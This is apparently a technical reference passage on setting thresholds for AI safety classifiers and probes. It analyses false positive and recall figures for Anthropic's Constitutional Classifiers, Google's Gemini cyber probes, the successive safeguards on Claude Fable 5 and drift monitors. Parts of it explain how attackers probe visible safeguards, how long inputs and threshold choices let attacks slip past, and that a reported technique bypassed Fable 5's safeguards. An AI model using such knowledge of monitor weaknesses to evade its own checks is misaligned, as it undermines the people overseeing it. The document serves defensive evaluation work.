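A result like this applies only to the classifiers and thresholds that people attacked. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (May 2025) warns that the classifiers planned for release were smaller than the publicly tested ones and had a lower target FPR, so they might be less robust. In automated tests, however, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks that had extracted harmful detail in the earlier reward programme, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks, though nobody had designed those attacks to beat the release candidate.

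### Constitutional Classifiers++

The 2025 refusal rates are now mainly of historical interest. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor that reads each response together with the prompt, because some harmful responses look innocent on their own. They tested four systems in turn, counting high-risk vulnerabilities. These are attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model:

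| System | Refusals on live traffic | Vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 |

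The final system's refusal rate comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in which the classifier scored live traffic but did not block anything. The other systems' rates come from their first week on production traffic. All of these rates include refusals of harmful requests, but such requests are so rare that the refusal rate should be close to the false positive rate.

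Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 0.38-point increase from 2025, which was measured on a different model's traffic and with classifiers for chemical weapons alone. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the older design, with separate input and output classifiers, and it refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system's rate is 32% lower than that, and two intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

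The evidence that the final system is the most robust is also weak. If it had the same vulnerability rate as the older design, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of revealing one or none. Anthropic had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards before testing the last two systems. No participant found a universal jailbreak for either system, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the one that uses both a small and a larger classifier.

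#### How the thresholds fit together

For the first two systems in the table, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, a target they do not explain. On live traffic, the systems refused less than that, at rates of 0.073% and 0.038%. Tehabsim and colleagues found that realised rates were higher than the target when they moved thresholds from curated instructions to real users' prompts. WildChat also contains real users' prompts, so it may be a more cautious stand-in for a company's traffic than curated instructions are, but one of the realised rates still differed from the target by a factor of 2.6.

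The two later systems need more than one threshold. A classifier that uses little compute scores every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. The first classifier can't refuse anything itself, so its threshold can be low. In the system with a small and a larger classifier, Cunningham and colleagues set the small one's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's internal data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one. They set the larger one's threshold so that, used alone, it had a false positive rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

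In the final system, the first classifier is a linear probe on the chat model's internal states, and it sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The system then adds 0.55 times the probe's logit to 0.45 times the larger classifier's logit and compares the sum with the refusal threshold. Of a million exchanges, about 55,000 reach the larger classifier and 500 end in a refusal. Lowering the probe's threshold would therefore mostly use more computing power, while lowering the refusal threshold would directly increase the refusals users see.

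The low-compute classifier limits how many attacks the system can catch, because the high-compute one never sees an exchange that scores below the lower threshold. In an earlier Anthropic study, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that adding a low-compute filter sometimes gave slightly better results than using the high-compute classifier alone. They think the two made different mistakes, so the filter removed more false positives than true ones. They also warn that the advantage could disappear if attackers found it easier to fool the filter.

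### Thresholds on a response still being written

Anthropic's original output classifier scores a response after every token (a word or part of a word), rather than once at the end. Each score estimates whether the complete response will be harmful. The system stops the response as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so the highest score determines whether the response is completed.

Longer responses are more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each token had an independent chance of 1 in 100,000 of triggering a false alarm, the FPR would be about 0.1% for responses of 100 tokens and about 1% for responses of 1,000. Neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores, so the real rate rises more slowly. The operator should base the threshold on the highest score in each benign response, using a sample whose lengths match live traffic.

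An output classifier can stop a harmful response too late, after the user has read harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 responses to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They took each response that the output classifier had blocked, cut it at the token where the score crossed the threshold, and had a language model judge the text the user would already have read. The model judged that text harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts. A lower threshold would stop responses earlier but also interrupt more benign ones.

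The output also has to stop as soon as the classifier flags it. One participant in the prototype test seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, but the apparent success came from a software error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

#### Maximum, window and moving average

Comparing every token's score with the threshold makes the system sensitive to a single odd token. Averaging the scores reduces this sensitivity, but the average can cover the whole text, a short window or mostly the latest tokens. An exponential moving average gives more weight to recent scores:

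new average = α × latest score + (1 − α) × previous average

With α at 0.5, the latest token counts for half of the average, the one before it for a quarter, the one before that for an eighth, and so on. Consider two texts of 100 tokens in which nearly every token scores 0.1. The benign one has a single token at 0.9, perhaps the name of a poison in a crime story. The harmful one has four tokens in a row at 0.7. These are the scores that each method would compare with the threshold:

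| Method | Benign text | Harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| Highest single token | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Highest average over four tokens | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Highest moving average, α = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| Average over the whole text | 0.108 | 0.124 |

No threshold on the highest single-token score flags the harmful text without also flagging the benign one. A threshold of 0.6 on either the four-token window or the moving average flags only the harmful text. The average over the whole text is also higher for the harmful text, but the gap is tiny and would shrink to 0.0002 in a text of 10,000 tokens.

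During training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over windows of several lengths. With the FPR on WildChat fixed at 0.1%, attacks succeeded least often with a window of about 16 tokens. Shorter windows leave more isolated spikes in the scores, while longer ones can dilute a short harmful passage. When the probe is running, they use an exponential moving average instead because it requires storing only one number between tokens, but they did not compare it with the window.

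Training also has to account for the repeated scoring. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one goes on to describe a weapon. If every token counts equally in training, the classifier learns to score the shared paragraph at about 0.5, since half of the responses that begin this way are harmful. Harmless openings would then score too close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scored highest. With this weighting, a low score on the opening of a harmful response adds little to the training loss, while a single high score in a harmless response adds a lot. Combining the weighting with the window led to fewer successful attacks than either technique alone.

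### The same threshold on harder chemistry

People with specialised questions can be refused much more often than the overall refusal rate suggests. Sharma and colleagues ran the chemical-weapons classifiers on harmless exam questions. The false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The classifiers apparently could not distinguish advanced chemistry from restricted chemistry.

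Exam questions are not typical of what people ask a chatbot, so Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The chat model refused 3.6% of these, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The added 3.4% is nine times the increase on ordinary Claude.ai traffic but far below the rate on GPQA. If one message in 1,000 resembled the GPQA questions, an FPR of 26% on those messages would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall FPR.

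To compare classifiers of different sizes fairly, Sharma and colleagues set each one's threshold to give the same robustness to attacks. Larger classifiers generally had a lower FPR on both exams. They conclude that these false positives come mostly from a lack of ability, which better models will reduce. But they fixed robustness at only 20%, far below what a deployed system needs, so the comparison does not show how low the FPR on difficult chemistry would be at a practical threshold.

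Retraining a classifier against new attacks can raise its false positive rate (FPR). In Anthropic's safeguards report, adding variations of known jailbreaks to the training data reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but the FPR on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic suggests adding more harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data. It also exempts some users from the classifiers after checking their organisation and security practices, which helps those users without raising the threshold for everyone else.

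### Google's weighted errors

Google DeepMind chose its threshold by weighing different types of error against each other, instead of fixing a false-positive budget. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read Gemini 2.5 Flash's internal states as it processes the user's input, and they do not classify partly written responses. The research informed the probes that Google runs on Gemini, but the published error rates come from test sets, not the deployed system.

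Harmless requests in this field can look a lot like attacks. A security engineer may ask how a famous data breach worked, or want help finding vulnerabilities in the company's own code. Kramár and colleagues call these requests hard negatives and treat mistakes on them as less serious than mistakes on ordinary traffic. Their metric is a weighted average of error rates:

weighted error = sum of (weight × error rate) / sum of weights

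The weights are:

- 50 for the FPR on ordinary benign prompts
- 2 for the FPR on hard negatives
- 5 for the miss rate on each kind of attack

They try different thresholds on validation data and keep the one with the lowest weighted error. The paper's list of datasets marks only two for validation, short ordinary prompts and short attacks. The threshold would then minimise:

(50 × FPR + 5 × miss rate) / 55

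Lowering the threshold reduces this error only if the TPR rises more than ten times as much as the FPR, so the slope of the ROC curve at the best threshold is about 10. The weight of 2 on hard negatives does not affect this choice, but it affects the errors the paper reports for its test data.

These weights apply to error rates, so they do not mean that a single false alarm is ten times as bad as a single miss. Benign prompts vastly outnumber attacks. Under the cost rule from the section on classifier errors, a slope of 10 implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm if one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, and about 100,000 times as bad if one in a million is. An operator who copies the weights 50 and 5 therefore makes a different judgement about harm if attacks are more or less common in their traffic.

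#### Changing the weight on misses

Kramár and colleagues first gave misses a weight of 1. They changed it to 5 because the probes missed too many attacks, and published both sets of results. These are the rates for the probe they selected for further experiments:

| Error on test data | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
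| Short attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks from automated red-teaming missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

With the higher weight, the probe catches about 8 percentage points more of the short attacks and flags half a point more of the ordinary prompts, a ratio of roughly 16 to 1. That is worthwhile if the required ratio is 10 to 1, but not at the original weights, which require 50 to 1. Part of the difference may come from comparing different training runs, because Kramár and colleagues also used the metric to choose the best of 100 runs for each design.

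Google's researchers also tried strict limits on the FPR, but sudden jumps made the results confusing. With a limit of 0.5%, a probe at 0.49% passes and one at 0.51% fails, although users would hardly notice the difference. A weighted error changes smoothly but doesn't guarantee any maximum FPR. The selected probe's FPR of 0.7% means 7,000 flags per million ordinary prompts, which is 14 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system. The comparison is rough because the two systems look for different harms and all the ordinary short prompts in Google's test were about coding, which is close to the probe's subject.

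The paper reports combined error rates of 2.6% for the selected probe and 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, but applying the stated weights to the published separate rates gives 4.2% and 3.1%. The paper may have grouped the datasets differently, so the separate rates are a better guide.

#### How long inputs upset the threshold

Gemini accepts inputs of about a million tokens, such as an entire collection of software. Training probes on inputs this long cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so Kramár and colleagues mostly trained the probes and set their thresholds on short prompts. They then tested them on inputs that averaged over 900,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on how each probe combined its scores for individual tokens:

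| Method | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average over all tokens | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 1.0% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single tokens | 1.9% | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

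Averaging scores over the whole input misses nearly all the long attacks, because one harmful request barely changes the average of 900,000 scores. Methods that use the highest score flag too many long harmless inputs, because a threshold that few short prompts exceed is far too low for an input with hundreds of times as many chances to exceed it. The probe that used the highest single-token scores caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of long harmless inputs.

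The last row is the selected probe. It takes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens, using weights learned in training, and uses the highest average. Its FPR on long inputs was less than twice that on short ones. But the long-input FPR was measured on only 812 benign prompts, so 1.2% represents ten false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 2.3%.

The moving average did much worse here than Anthropic's use of it might suggest. Besides the difference in length, Google's version used a simpler probe on a single layer of the model, trained without the window and weighting that Cunningham and colleagues used. Kramár and colleagues did not test a separate threshold for long inputs. Setting one based on long benign examples could also bring the FPR back down, but the probe would then miss more long attacks.

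#### Two thresholds on one probe

A probe takes less compute than a full language model but makes more mistakes on some kinds of attack. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a system that uses two thresholds on the probe's score. It allows inputs that score at or below the lower threshold, flags those that score at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's probe can flag an input without a second check, unlike the probe in Anthropic's final system, so the upper threshold has to be high enough to avoid false alarms.

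The same weighted error determines both thresholds. For each validation example, Kramár and colleagues compare the error from using the probe with the error from using the language model. They start with the language model classifying every example, then switch those with the lowest and highest probe scores to the probe, choosing at each step the examples that add the least error per call saved. Stopping at different points gives the best pair of thresholds for each number of language model calls. Error was lowest when about 8% of inputs went to the language model. It was lower than the error of either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

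An operator could get a cost between those of two threshold pairs by choosing at random which pair to apply to each input. Kramár and colleagues advise against this for misuse classifiers, because an attacker could resend a request until the more lenient pair was applied.

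## Claude Fable 5: changing the safeguards after launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and has revised the safeguards on its Fable models several times since. Most of its announcements report how much less often the safeguards trigger. That reduction is not the same as a lower false positive rate, and readers can infer little from it about recall.

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, but the two have different classifiers around them. When a classifier flags a Fable request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Another classifier checks for distillation, the mass querying of a model to train a competing one.

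### The launch settings

At launch, Anthropic said it had tuned the safeguards conservatively, that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. It sent most biology and chemistry requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, whether or not they looked dangerous.

A fallback annoys users less than a refusal, so it can justify a lower threshold. If a fallback does a tenth as much damage as a refusal, the cost rule lowers a threshold of 0.1% probability of harm to about 0.01%.

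The 5% figure is hard to compare with the refusal rates of Anthropic's earlier classifiers because a session can contain many requests. If every request had the same independent chance of triggering a safeguard, 5% of sessions would correspond to 0.26% of requests in 20-request sessions and 0.05% in 100-request sessions. In practice, flags cluster because someone who asks one question about cells tends to ask another. A biology student could therefore get a fallback in nearly every session even if the average is below 5%. The figure also includes both correct and false flags.

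### Complaints about harmless requests

Constantin (2026) writes in *‘Access versus catastrophe’* that the over-blocking became a running joke. Users reported that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some sessions stopped mid-task.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test, shows where such blocks fell. The testers put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the general knowledge test, to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool:

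| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes.

The test's overall FPR of 36% depends on how many questions the testers took from each subject, so it doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary traffic and doesn't contradict the 5% of sessions. The rates by subject are more informative, although 15 questions is a small sample. The test is weak evidence for the testers' conclusion that the classifier fired more often on school biology than on virology, because a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten if the true rates were equal. The difference between biology and mathematics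 is far too large to be chance, and it fits Anthropic's decision to block almost all biology at launch.

In this test, a block produced an error message rather than an answer from Opus. The testers warn that one error can halt a larger job shared by several AI agents. A false alarm can therefore disrupt automated work much more than a chat, where the user still gets an answer.

### A safeguard that users could not see

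Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard against people using it to develop frontier language models. According to Anthropic's description, quoted by Willison (2026), the system would quietly make Fable 5 less effective, for example by modifying the prompt, instead of falling back to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Two days after launch, Anthropic noted in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that this description covered the safeguard's "initial version".

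Anthropic said in June that making this safeguard visible would mean more false positives, because people can probe a visible safeguard. Suppose a classifier has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others. Someone who sees which attempts are flagged can keep rewording, and has a 65% chance of getting at least one through in ten tries. Reducing that to about 10% would require catching 99% of attempts, which with the same classifier means a lower threshold and a higher FPR. Someone who can't see the flags doesn't know which attempt worked, or whether to keep trying.

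Hiding the flags from users also makes it harder for the operator to find the classifier's mistakes. Users whose harmless requests are flagged get worse answers without knowing why, so they can't complain, and complaints are one of the few ways to discover such errors.

### The safety margin

On June 12, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. On July 1, Anthropic restored Fable 5 with a new cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

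Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. This work fell within what the company calls the safety margin, the range of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch, which corresponds to a lower threshold.

Later in the summer, Anthropic listed which cyber requests the classifiers were supposed to block:

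| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | ransomware | block |
| High-risk dual use | developing exploits | block |
| Low-risk dual use | finding flaws that other tools can already find | allow many, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | debugging, log analysis | allow |

Before a threshold can produce this table, someone has to decide which category each kind of request belongs to. That decision determines which flags count as false positives.

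### Three ways to reduce flags

Suppose a coding service receives 1,000,000 requests. In 1,000 of them, the user wants a working exploit (code that uses a software flaw to break in), and in 4,000 the user wants to find flaws in source code. The operator initially counts both kinds as harmful. Each of the following changes cuts flags by 40%:

| | Exploit requests flagged | Flaw searches flagged | Other requests flagged | Total |
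|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 3,600 | 4,500 | 9,000 |
| Higher threshold | 700 | 2,800 | 1,900 | 5,400 |
| Better classifier | 900 | 3,600 | 900 | 5,400 |
| Flaw searches allowed | 900 | 0 | 4,500 | 5,400 |

Raising the threshold moves the operating point along the same ROC curve, which lowers the FPR from 0.45% to 0.19% but also lowers the TPR from 90% to 70%. A better classifier raises the curve, so the FPR falls to 0.09% while the TPR stays at 90%.

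Allowing flaw searches changes what counts as harmful, so the measured effect on the classifier's performance depends on which definition is used. Under the new definition, the true positive rate (TPR) stays at 90% and the false positive rate (FPR) falls from 0.81% to 0.45%. Under the old definition, the TPR falls from 90% to 18% and the FPR stays at 0.45%. The classifier treats all other requests as it did before.

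To tell the changes apart, an operator can score one fixed set of labelled requests with both versions of the classifier. With the old labels, a higher TPR at the same FPR means the ROC curve has risen. If the TPR at a fixed FPR is the same but both rates have dropped at the deployed threshold, the threshold has moved. Relabelling the set under the new rules shows how much of the change comes from redefinition.

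#### What a drop in flags leaves open

People outside the company usually see only the total number of flags, or a percentage change in it. The total can fall because the FPR fell, because the TPR fell, or because users sent fewer harmful requests. If harm is very rare and neither the traffic nor the definition changes, a large drop does imply a lower FPR, since nearly all the flags were false. But outsiders can infer almost nothing about recall from the drop. In the first example of this reference, only 90 of 10,089 flags were correct, so losing all 90 would reduce the total by less than 1%.

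The definition changed for Fable, and the traffic may have changed too. Dual-use requests from working biologists and security staff are also much more common than requests from would-be attackers, so flags that are correct by Anthropic's definition may be a sizeable share of all flags.

### The August biology update

On August 7, Anthropic changed the biology classifier, and biology fallbacks dropped by about 85% in its tests. By then, flagged biology requests went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) documents these steps:

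1. Staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, the rules that separate blocked from allowed content, and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic produced new training data from the new rules and retrained the classifier.
4. It checked that the new classifier still "generally" fired on harmful and dual-use research content.

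Step 1 is an unusual redefinition because Anthropic had never thought that questions about lab results or symptoms were dangerous. It had chosen to block them because it could not yet reliably separate them from dangerous ones. The new rules brought the classifier closer to what Anthropic had always wanted to block, and they still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design.

Step 3 could have raised the ROC curve, and Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. A diagram in the post also shows the boundary between allowed and blocked content moving, which leaves a narrower safety margin. A new threshold would have that effect, but so would retraining with the same threshold, and Anthropic doesn't mention changing the threshold. It also gives no FPR or recall, so the 85% can't be divided among the three kinds of change.

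If the new classifier still catches every request it should, the figure implies that such requests made up at most 15% of biology fallbacks before the update. That's plausible for a classifier that fired on nearly all biology. If they had made up 10%, the update would have raised precision (their share of fallbacks) from 10% to 67%. If they had made up 30%, the new classifier would be missing at least half of them.

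### Fable 5.1: a wider margin and fewer false positives

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, along with a wider safety margin for cyber misuse. A wider margin would normally increase false positives, but Anthropic does not say what the margin is wider than. The remark follows a comparison with Opus 5, whose safeguards trigger less often, so it may mean only that the margin is wider than Opus 5's. If the margin is also wider than Fable 5's, a better classifier or a new definition must explain the drop in false positives.

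The definition certainly changed. Fable 5.1 may look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Anthropic considers more useful to defenders, but not in compiled programs, where the people searching are more often attackers who don't have the source.

There is also some evidence that the classifier improved. Anthropic collected cyber-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and 4.8 and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer of these than Fable 5's did, though more than Opus 5's. On a separate set of harmful examples, the Fable 5.1 safeguards reached the top of the recall scale. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in an automated test that let an attacking model make up to 400 calls per task and return to an earlier point after a block. The security firm Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and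 got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

A higher ROC curve would produce fewer blocks on defensive work with no visible loss of robustness, so this result is much better evidence of one than a count of flags. But a perfect score on a recall test can't rule out a small decline. If the test had 300 examples, a perfect score would still be compatible with a miss rate of 1%. The card's test of vulnerability searches has a different weakness, because Anthropic drew the examples from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged. The test therefore leaves out searches that the probes missed, which may also be the hardest for the classifiers to detect.

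#### One percentage, two descriptions

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes the improvement in two ways. It first reports a 60% cut in false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to look for vulnerabilities, and later reports about 60% fewer interventions per Claude Code session. Interventions include correct flags, so the two figures would normally differ.

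The first description also depends on the new definition. The July rules already allowed some searches for flaws, so blocking those was a false positive under either set of rules. Blocking searches for flaws that other models couldn't find was correct in July. Allowing them in September removes flags, but those flags count as false positives only under the September rules, which did not exist when the classifier raised them.

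The 60% cut is relative to the previous safeguards on Fable 5, not those from launch, and the July classifier had flagged more harmless coding requests than its predecessor. For example, if the July classifier had raised interventions from 100 to 150, a 60% cut would leave 60, which is only 40% below the launch level.

Interventions per session is also a different measure from the share of sessions with a fallback, which Anthropic reported in June. If five of 100 sessions have four interventions each and the rest have none, removing three from each of the five cuts total interventions by 75%, but 5% of sessions still have at least one.

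The September announcement also restates the August result, but it applies the 85% reduction to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, whereas the August figure covered all biology-related fallbacks across Anthropic's products. A classifier could achieve the September figure while still blocking nearly every professional question, in which case biology-related fallbacks overall would fall by less than 85%.

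### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9. In early testing across three products, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Cybersecurity blocks fell about 60% and biology blocks about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, the three percentages imply that cybersecurity accounted for roughly three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks. Biology's share would then have grown from a quarter to a third. Two successive 60% cuts would leave cyber blocks 84% below the level before Fable 5.1, but this estimate is rough because the September figure is per Claude Code session and the November one covers several products.

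Fable 5.2's safeguards still block a lot of ordinary professional work, including penetration testing and most biology research tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications send flagged cyber requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, but developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

Some of the drop could have come from changes in who uses Fable. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions recently expanded programmes that give vetted security and life-science organisations access to Mythos. Penetration testers regularly trigger flags, so each one who moves to Mythos reduces the number of flags on Fable, even if the classifier stays the same. Running both versions' classifiers on the same stored requests would rule this out.

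The robustness claim is more informative than the drop in blocks because it concerns misses. But robustness describes how well a classifier withstands deliberate attacks, and it can stay the same while the classifier misses more undisguised harmful requests. A TPR for each category of harm, at the FPR on current traffic, would cover those misses too.

### A monitor that does not block

Anthropic also monitors conversations without interrupting them. In its self-assessment of October 2026, it reported that one such monitor caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at an FPR of 1%. The monitor must therefore have caught less than 78% of the rest; if a quarter of the flagged conversations were high-priority, it would have caught about 73% of the others.

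An FPR of 1% is about 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's best published blocking system. In a blocking system, it would disrupt 10,000 harmless conversations per million. In a review queue, users notice nothing, but checking their conversations takes time and reduces their privacy somewhat. If the stronger classifier would flag one conversation in 1,000, the monitor would send about 10,800 conversations per million to the queue, and the stronger classifier would also flag 780 of them, or 7%.

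Reading 10,800 conversations at two minutes each takes 360 hours, so reviewers on a large service could not keep up. If the stronger classifier checked the queue first, it would run on about 1.1% of traffic instead of all of it, and reviewers would get only the 780. An operator can also sort the queue by priority, in which case the 94% matters more than the 78%.

The drawback of review is that the user already has the answer by the time a reviewer sees the conversation. Review works for misuse that builds up over many conversations, since the operator can still close the account, but it's a poor defence against a single answer that does serious damage.

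The 78% measures the monitor's agreement with a stronger classifier, not its recall. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them, with no false alarms. The monitor catches 78% of those, or 624. Its recall is 62% if it misses all of the other 200 and 82% if it catches them all. The lower figure is more likely when the two classifiers were trained on similar data, because they will tend to miss the same conversations, and the 78% doesn't count a jailbreak that evades both as a miss.

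Errors by the stronger classifier can also make the monitor look worse than it is. If 100 of 1,000 reference flags were false alarms and the monitor flagged none of those 100, its measured catch rate could be 78% even though it caught 780 of the 900 conversations that were actually harmful, or 87%. When harm is rare, the stronger classifier's errors hardly affect the monitor's FPR. Even if the monitor flagged all 200 harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed, counting them as false positives would add only 0.02 percentage points to the FPR.

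People could estimate the true recall by labelling a random sample of the conversations that neither classifier flagged, but with 200 missed cases per million, only about one in 5,000 sampled conversations would be a miss.

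## A drift experiment: when traffic changes and the threshold no longer fits

Anthropic changed the Fable safeguards deliberately. A threshold can also stop fitting when the operator changes nothing, because the messages change. Engineers call this drift.

### Three kinds of drift

Take again a service with 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and a threshold with a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 0.1%. The threshold stays fixed, and each row changes one thing about the traffic:

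| What changes | FPR | TPR | Flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1% | 70% | 1,070 | 6.5% |
| Benign traffic: a hospital group signs up | 0.3% | 70% | 3,070 | 2.3% |
| Prevalence: harmful requests triple | 0.1% | 70% | 1,210 | 17% |
| Attacks: a new jailbreak gets lower scores | 0.1% | 40% | 1,040 | 3.8% |

Changes in benign traffic affect the FPR, and changes in attacks affect the TPR. A change in prevalence affects neither rate but does change precision. It also changes the probability that a given calibrated score corresponds to, which Elkan's conversion can correct. In practice, these three changes often happen together, since a new product brings new users and new attackers.

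Attack drift is the hardest to notice. In the example it removes 30 of 1,070 flags, and a count of that size varies by about 30 from chance alone. The hospital's messages triple the number of flags, so reviewers would notice within a day.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured attack drift over ten months of 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of a dataset with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

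The benign prompts came from real users, but about 3,000 of the jailbreaks were simulated. Piet and colleagues sampled them from 76 templates on a website, favouring those with the most votes or the fastest-growing vote counts at the time. The dataset therefore shows how attackers move between published jailbreaks, but not how they respond to a particular filter.

### Monitoring the scores

The surest way to detect drift is to label a fresh sample and measure the error rates again, but labels can take days or weeks, while scores are available immediately. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested a monitor that raises an alarm when the distribution of scores changes.

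The monitor compares the latest scores with a fixed reference set from normal traffic. For any score x, let F(x) be the share of a set that scores x or lower. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

D = maximum over x of |F_window(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose 98 of 100 reference prompts score below 0.2. Then 30 prompts of a new kind enter the window of the latest 100 prompts, all scoring above 0.2. About 69 scores in the window are now below 0.2, so the gap between the two proportions is about 0.29. The alarm level in one of Leong's tests was 0.292, so the alarm would go off at about this point.

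The monitor recalculates D after every prompt, so a large gap has many opportunities to arise by chance. Leong therefore ran 50 streams of harmless prompts with no shift, recorded the highest D in each, and set the alarm level at the 97th percentile of those 50 maxima. That level depends on the top two or three values, so it is a noisy estimate. One of the 50 streams contained the prompts that Leong later used to count false alarms, so the false-alarm rates are not fully independent of the alarm levels.

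### The 800 runs

Leong tested four classifiers. Two were small models trained on WildGuardMix, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and the others were Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma. Each run began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds:

- paraphrases of harmful prompts
- harmful prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore
- harmful passages inside long harmless texts
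- jailbreaks from public collections
- harmful prompts with a suffix that an algorithm had optimised

The experiment used 20 random seeds and windows of 100 or 200 prompts, for a total of 800 runs. A run counted as a validated detection if the alarm went off after the new prompts began and no alarm went off in a paired stream with no shift. Of the 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) met this standard. With the 100-prompt window, the alarm took an average of 39.7 prompts to go off.

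The monitor raised an alarm in every run. Of the other 106 runs, 68 had an alarm before the shift began, 45 had one on the paired stream, and seven had both. The 86.8% therefore reflects false alarms and is a poor measure of missed shifts.

The delay depended on both the classifier and the kind of shift. These are the average delays, in prompts, over both window sizes:

| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Public jailbreaks | Suffixes |
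|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
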